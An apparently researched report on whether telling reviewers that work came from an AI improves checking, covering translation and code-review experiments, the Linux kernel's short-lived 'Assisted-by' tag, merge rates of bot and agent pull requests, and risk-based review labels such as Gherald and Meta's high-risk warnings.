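*An Eye for Trust* doesn't show how people treat an AI's work compared with a colleague's. The method section mentions participants getting help from either a peer or GitHub Copilot, and one figure caption describes greater visual effort with Copilot. But these passages appear to come from a different experiment, because the reported results cover only seniority and priority, and every stated author was human.

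### Which explanations could the experiments have detected?

The experiments were most likely to detect a general attitude to machines. If distrust of machines were strong and widespread and made people check harder, any experiment that puts both labels on the same work should show it, whatever the task. Researchers have run several such experiments, some with hundreds of participants, and the results don't consistently point one way. A large effect of this kind is unlikely, though opposite attitudes among participants could still cancel out.

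The label may also affect scrutiny by implying different instructions. Comparing translation, where the label often implies a different task, with code review, where it usually doesn't, tests this indirectly. Nobody has varied the label and the instructions separately, which would take many more people. In the Bologna experiment, the margin of error for the label's effect was about 6.5 points of HTER. If the same 47 students had been split between two sets of instructions, the margin for the difference in the label's effect between the two groups would have been about 13 points. Differing instructions are still the most convincing explanation for why Daems and Macken's professionals edited machine translations less when they knew a machine had produced them.

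The experiments were worse at detecting effects of experience. Ryan and colleagues made the right comparison by giving students and professionals the same patches, but each sample had only 24 people. The label's effect on ratings would have had to differ between the two groups by nearly two points on a seven-point scale to be detectable. Comparisons between the student and professional translation experiments are weaker still, because the texts and languages also differed.

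Researchers have hardly tested expectations about errors, because they rarely reported which kinds of error people caught under each label. Butler and colleagues and Khojah and colleagues have already collected review comments that could provide some evidence.

Social effects were the hardest to detect because the participants reviewed work by strangers or invented authors, who would never read the corrections, answer a question or share the blame for a missed mistake. If a label had no effect under those conditions, that is only weak evidence that it would have none between colleagues.

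## Would disclosing machine origin improve checking at work?

No workplace trial in the available evidence randomizes whether real work carries a provenance label, so the case for disclosure rests on laboratory results, records of real projects and experience with existing rules. These suggest that a label helps most when machine work is fairly rare, authors label it reliably, and reviewers know what to do differently when they see the label.

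### What reviewers are told now

Translators usually learn where a text came from through the type of job. The 2015 edition of ISO 17100 requires a second person to revise a human translation and excludes post-edited machine output, which ISO 18587, published in 2017, covers. An agency that follows both standards has to decide which service it is selling, so the person who checks the text normally knows whether a machine produced it. The label comes with different pay and instructions, so it is hard to change without changing those too.

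Some software projects require contributors to disclose AI use, and others ban AI-generated work. In October 2025, the council of Fedora, a Linux distribution, approved a policy that requires disclosure when a significant part of a contribution comes unchanged from an AI tool. Open Source Says No, a catalogue of bans, listed 22 projects in November 2026, including the browser engine Servo and the operating system Redox OS. A ban implies that all accepted work is human, and it gives anyone who did use AI a reason to hide it.

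AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template projects can adopt, forbids notes about AI tools. Contributors may use any tools they like in private, but they must test and understand every change and write the description themselves. Brooks's *What should an AI policy actually govern?* (2026), a guide from the software company Red Hat, also prioritizes human accountability over banning particular tools.

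### The Linux kernel's AI tag

For part of 2026, contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had to label patches made with AI assistance. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the kernel's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, agreed at a 2025 meeting that a person must answer for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. Under the resulting rule, released with Linux 7.0, contributors had to add a line beginning "Assisted-by" with the name and version of the AI model.

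By July, maintainers disagreed about whether the tag helped. Jeff Layton proposed removing it because not everyone followed the rule and nobody had made clear what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected that he used the tag to decide how to review a patch. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) agreed with Kroah-Hartman and found even incomplete labeling useful. David Hildenbrand (2026) got little from the tag because he couldn't tell whether authors who left it out had used an LLM, or how authors who included it had used one.

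The rule didn't define how much help called for a tag. As one participant in the discussion noted, an LLM might have written the whole patch from a single request, or the author might have carefully reviewed what it wrote. Those patches need different amounts of checking. In replies to a patch that Jonathan Corbet (2026) posted, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing what the LLM had done, such as design, code or tests. The project instead shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", as an earlier version of the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* shows. The change removed the free advertising for AI companies but gave reviewers no more information.

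In October, Sasha Levin, who had submitted the original document, proposed dropping the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 changes in a test version of Linux 7.3 carried it, although developers were thought to use AI much more widely. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the tag, and the Linux kernel documentation no longer mentions it.

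When many authors don't label their AI-assisted work, a missing label is weak evidence that a change was made without AI. Suppose AI helped with 40% of the changes, but only 10% of all changes were labeled. AI would then have helped with a third of the unlabeled changes (30 out of every 90), and a reviewer who checked unlabeled changes less carefully would do so for three-quarters of the AI-assisted work.

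Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made. *Corporate Linux* (LPAR, 2026), a critical blog post, quotes a news report of a suggestion to put this information in the cover letter, which introduces a set of patches, instead of the permanent record. Reviewers would then have it when they need it. The blogger objects that it will later be hard to tell whether AI-written code introduced a defect. This concern is reasonable, but it is separate from how carefully people review the patch.

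### Machine-made pull requests in real projects

In 2017 and 2018, a bug-fixing program called Repairnator monitored open-source Java projects for failed tests and tried to generate fixes. The researchers behind it submitted its patches under the name of an invented developer, Luc Esape, because they thought people might hold a bot's work to a higher standard. After a project merged a patch, they revealed that a bot had written it. *Repairnator Patches Programs Automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) reports that developers accepted five patches.

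Those five patches show that developers will merge some machine-written fixes when they think a person wrote them. But the researchers did not submit comparable patches under a bot's name, so it is unclear whether the disguise helped.

Pull requests from bots that identify themselves have fared worse than those from people. Wyrich and colleagues (2021), in *Bots Don't Mind Waiting, Do They?*, found that GitHub projects merged 37% of bots' pull requests and 73% of humans'. The bots' requests also waited longer for a response, even though their changes were smaller on average. Prejudice could explain these differences, but so could the kind of changes bots propose. Many bots propose routine updates to outside software that a project uses. Maintainers can safely postpone these updates, and a newer one often makes an older request obsolete.

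The gap is smaller for some recent coding agents. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) found that projects merged 84% of 567 pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Code and 91% of human ones. Developers had used the agent more for documentation, tests and reorganizing code, so the two sets contained different kinds of work. Agarwal and colleagues, as described earlier, found that projects merged agents' requests several times faster than human ones, whereas the bots' requests had taken longer to merge than human ones.

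A difference in the type of work can create a gap in acceptance rates even if the label has no effect. Suppose that projects accept 90% of documentation changes and 60% of new features, whoever wrote them. If documentation makes up 80% of an agent's requests and 20% of the humans', and the rest are new features, projects will accept 84% of the agent's requests and 66% of the humans'. The agent appears to do better by 18 percentage points only because it does easier work.

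Researchers can adjust for the type and size of a change, but its quality is harder to measure. They also have to identify the agents' work, often from traces such as a line naming the tool. If a developer deletes that line, researchers count the request as human. They then compare openly machine-made work with a mixture of human and undisclosed AI work, which may understate or overstate the real differences.

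### Arguments for telling reviewers

Knowing the source could help reviewers look for mistakes that machines typically make. In Tang and colleagues' study, participants who were told the source fixed more bugs, but they seem to have done so mainly by working harder. Typical errors change as models improve, so a reviewer who learned them two years ago may now be looking for the wrong ones. A label listing a particular tool's current problems would be more useful than the word "AI", but someone would have to keep it up to date.

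Reviewers who know that an AI wrote something can also ask for the prompt, which almost half of Khojah and colleagues' participants used. In June 2026, Antipov reported on calls for open-source developers to publish their prompts alongside their code. This makes sense for short requests, but an agent's work may follow a long conversation that could take longer to read than the patch. The prompt can also contain a mistake, such as the wrong formula, and code that follows it will give wrong answers. A short statement of what the change should do, with an example to test, would give reviewers most of the benefit of seeing the prompt.

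Disclosure also helps reviewers decide what to read first. One Linux kernel maintainer said on the project's mailing list that they used it to decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it. This matters to people with too much to review. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* describes a reviewer who quit that role over the volume of poor AI-generated patches. Giving AI patches a low priority protects reviewers' time, but it doesn't necessarily improve the reviews, and it may leave patches unchecked for weeks, including ones that fix serious bugs.

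### Arguments against telling them

A label can encourage prejudice, as it may have done among Cao and Zhou's translation students. At work, this could lead to unfair ratings and needless edits. But Butler and colleagues found no detectable penalty at Microsoft when the disclosure also named a human author. An employer worried about prejudice could start with a similar disclosure, stating that a person used the tool and is responsible for the result.

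An accurate label may also mislead reviewers about their task, since Daems and Macken's translators did better work under false labels. An agency could hardly adopt false labels as a policy, and it would lose its translators' trust if they found out. If the translators did less under accurate labels because they associate post-editing with light correction, the agency can tell them clearly what standard the text must meet and pay them for the time it takes.

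Work without a label might get less attention. A programmer in a hurry might assume that a colleague's unlabeled code is safe, much as one of Teixeira's translators skipped exact matches. Researchers have hardly measured this in code review. A partial remedy is to require every item to state whether the author used AI, as Butler and colleagues did. Reviewers then have no reason to take a missing statement as a sign of human work, since it means that someone forgot it. They could still trust the "no AI" items too much, and the remedy depends on honest authors.

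Authors who expect disclosure to bring a slower or harsher review have a reason to say nothing, so the most conscientious people end up with the extra scrutiny. The kernel's rule had this weakness because maintainers had no reliable way to detect a missing tag, although the rule warned that omitting it could hurt a patch's chances. Hiding the source from reviewers avoids the penalty, but they may guess the source anyway.

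### When most of the work carries the label

The more work is labeled as machine-generated, the less the label helps reviewers decide what to check closely. In Linux, such a label would already cover a growing share of fixes. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports numerous AI-assisted fixes in a test version of Linux 7.4.

The extra work is easy to calculate. Suppose that all items are the same length and that a label makes a reviewer spend 60% more time on an item, as it did for the longest passage in Khojah and colleagues' experiment. Labeling 10% of the items adds 6% to the total time, and labeling 90% adds 54%. Few teams can increase their reviewing time by half. If the total is fixed and reviewers still give each labeled item 1.6 times as long as an unlabeled one, the time has to come from somewhere else:

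| Share of items labeled | Extra total time, if available | Time per labeled item, fixed total | Time per unlabeled item, fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 51% more | 6% less |
| 50% | 30% | 23% more | 23% less |
| 90% | 54% | 4% more | 35% less |

The last two columns compare the time each item gets with the time it would get if nothing had a label. When the label is rare, reviewers can spend 50% more time on labeled items while barely reducing the time they spend on the rest. When it covers 90% of the work, labeled items get almost no extra time and the others get a third less. Reviewers would probably also stop reacting to a label they saw all day, which would make both effects smaller.

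A very common label also gives reviewers little information about where the errors are. Let *b* be the share of all items that are faulty and *q* the share that carry the label. Even if every faulty item is labeled, the error rate among labeled items can't be higher than *b*/*q*. If 5% of all changes are faulty and 10% have the label, up to half of the labeled changes could be faulty. If 90% have the label, the rate is at most 5.6%, barely above the 5% rate for all changes.

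At that stage, it could make more sense to label the remaining human work, if it has different faults from machine work. But reviewers deciding where to spend time need to know which items are likely to be wrong, and origin is only a rough guide to that.

### Labeling risk instead of origin

A risk label estimates how likely a piece of work is to contain a fault, whoever made it. Yu, Cogo and colleagues, in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, tested a tool called Gherald that shows reviewers the history behind a code change. It scores the author's experience and the past bugs in each affected file and method. The score for a file is:

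risk = log(recent changes + 2) × (recent bugs + 1) / (recent changes − recent bugs + 1)

Older changes and bugs count for less. A file with eight recent changes and three recent bugs scores six times as high as one with eight changes and no bugs. Gherald then converts the average for each change into a percentage of the highest score in the previous six months.

The researchers gave 26 participants the tool and 22 others the same task without it. Each person saw three small changes from a real Java project, two of which contained known bugs. They ranked the changes by risk, then reviewed them. The averages were:

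| | With Gherald | Without | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the true risk ranking (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.012 |
| Share of known bugs found | 30% | 12% | 0.03 |
| Known bugs found per hour | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.0503 |

This result is promising because it measures errors found instead of time or opinions, but the evidence is still thin. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.06 for the share of bugs found. Ninety people finished the experiment, but the researchers excluded 42 of them, including some who hadn't fully understood the task or had taken an unusually long or short time. Two-thirds of those who remained reviewed the same two buggy changes, so the result depends heavily on a couple of bugs. The researchers also ignored any other problems participants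 reported, so we can't tell whether Gherald's users raised more false alarms.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has tried risk labels on a much larger scale. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, describe a language model that estimates the chance that a code change will cause a serious failure. Changes in the riskiest 5% get a warning, with the suspicious lines highlighted. In a five-week experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 15,794 of these changes either to the standard review process or to a new one. The new process added a recommended reviewer and a message that appeared if the author tried to release the change without dealing with the risk. Authors could bypass the message by giving a reason. Compared with the standard process, the new one produced these relative changes:

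| | Change |
|---|---|
| Changes abandoned by their authors | 13.1% more |
| Changes whose final risk score fell below the threshold | 9.6% more |
| Review comments | 6.2% more |
| People commenting | 5.6% more |
| Time reviewers actively spent | 1.0% more |
| Time from submission to release | 0.5% more |

All these differences are statistically significant, but they don't isolate the effect of a risk label. An extra reviewer will produce more comments with or without a warning. The standard process may also have included the warning, in which case the experiment tested only the extra reviewer and the message.

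The lower risk scores are also hard to interpret. Authors could avoid the extra approval by getting their change's score below the threshold, so they may have made the code safer or only edited it in ways that lowered the score. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that they measured signs of a better review, not the number of failures prevented.

In a second experiment, they applied the new process to all 5,372 changes in the riskiest 2.5% and varied only how the software chose the extra reviewer. One version gave more weight to recent experience with the same files and author. Its recommended reviewers commented 9.9% more and approved 7.8% more changes, and total reviewing time rose by 10.8%. The final risk scores didn't differ significantly. This suggests that choosing the right reviewer can increase the attention a risky change gets, but it doesn't show that these reviewers found more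 bugs.

Risk labels have a clear advantage over origin labels because a company can decide how common they are. Meta's warning covers the riskiest 5% of changes even if AI writes nearly all the code. If a warning adds 60% to the time spent reviewing each of those changes, it adds only 3% to the total review time. Origin can still be a factor in calculating risk if a certain tool turns out to make more mistakes in a certain kind of work.

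However, the predictions have to be good. Before building Gherald, Yu and colleagues tried an existing prediction model on two projects. On Qt, a software framework, 49% of the model's warnings were correct, but it flagged only 17% of the faulty changes. On the Java project, the figures were 30% and 12%. A reviewer who checked less carefully whenever there was no warning would therefore do so on more than 80% of the faulty changes. Unlabeled human work carries the same danger, and a low risk score might make it worse because reviewers could take it as confirmation that the change is safe.

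Risk labels can also bring back prejudice in another form. Gherald's author score is highest for people who have contributed little to the project, so newcomers look risky before anyone reads their code. Inexperience may well predict bugs, but Microsoft's engineers already rated identical code lower when they thought a junior colleague had written it. Showing the file's history without the author's score would avoid some of this prejudice, but it would also leave out useful information.

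Another option is to label what the author has already checked. The Linux kernel kept a rule of this kind when it dropped its AI tag. An AI assistant that finds a bug must try to reproduce it, test its fix, and say clearly if it couldn't do either. A reviewer who reads that nobody has run a fix knows to test it, but couldn't learn this from the tag "Assisted-by: LLM".
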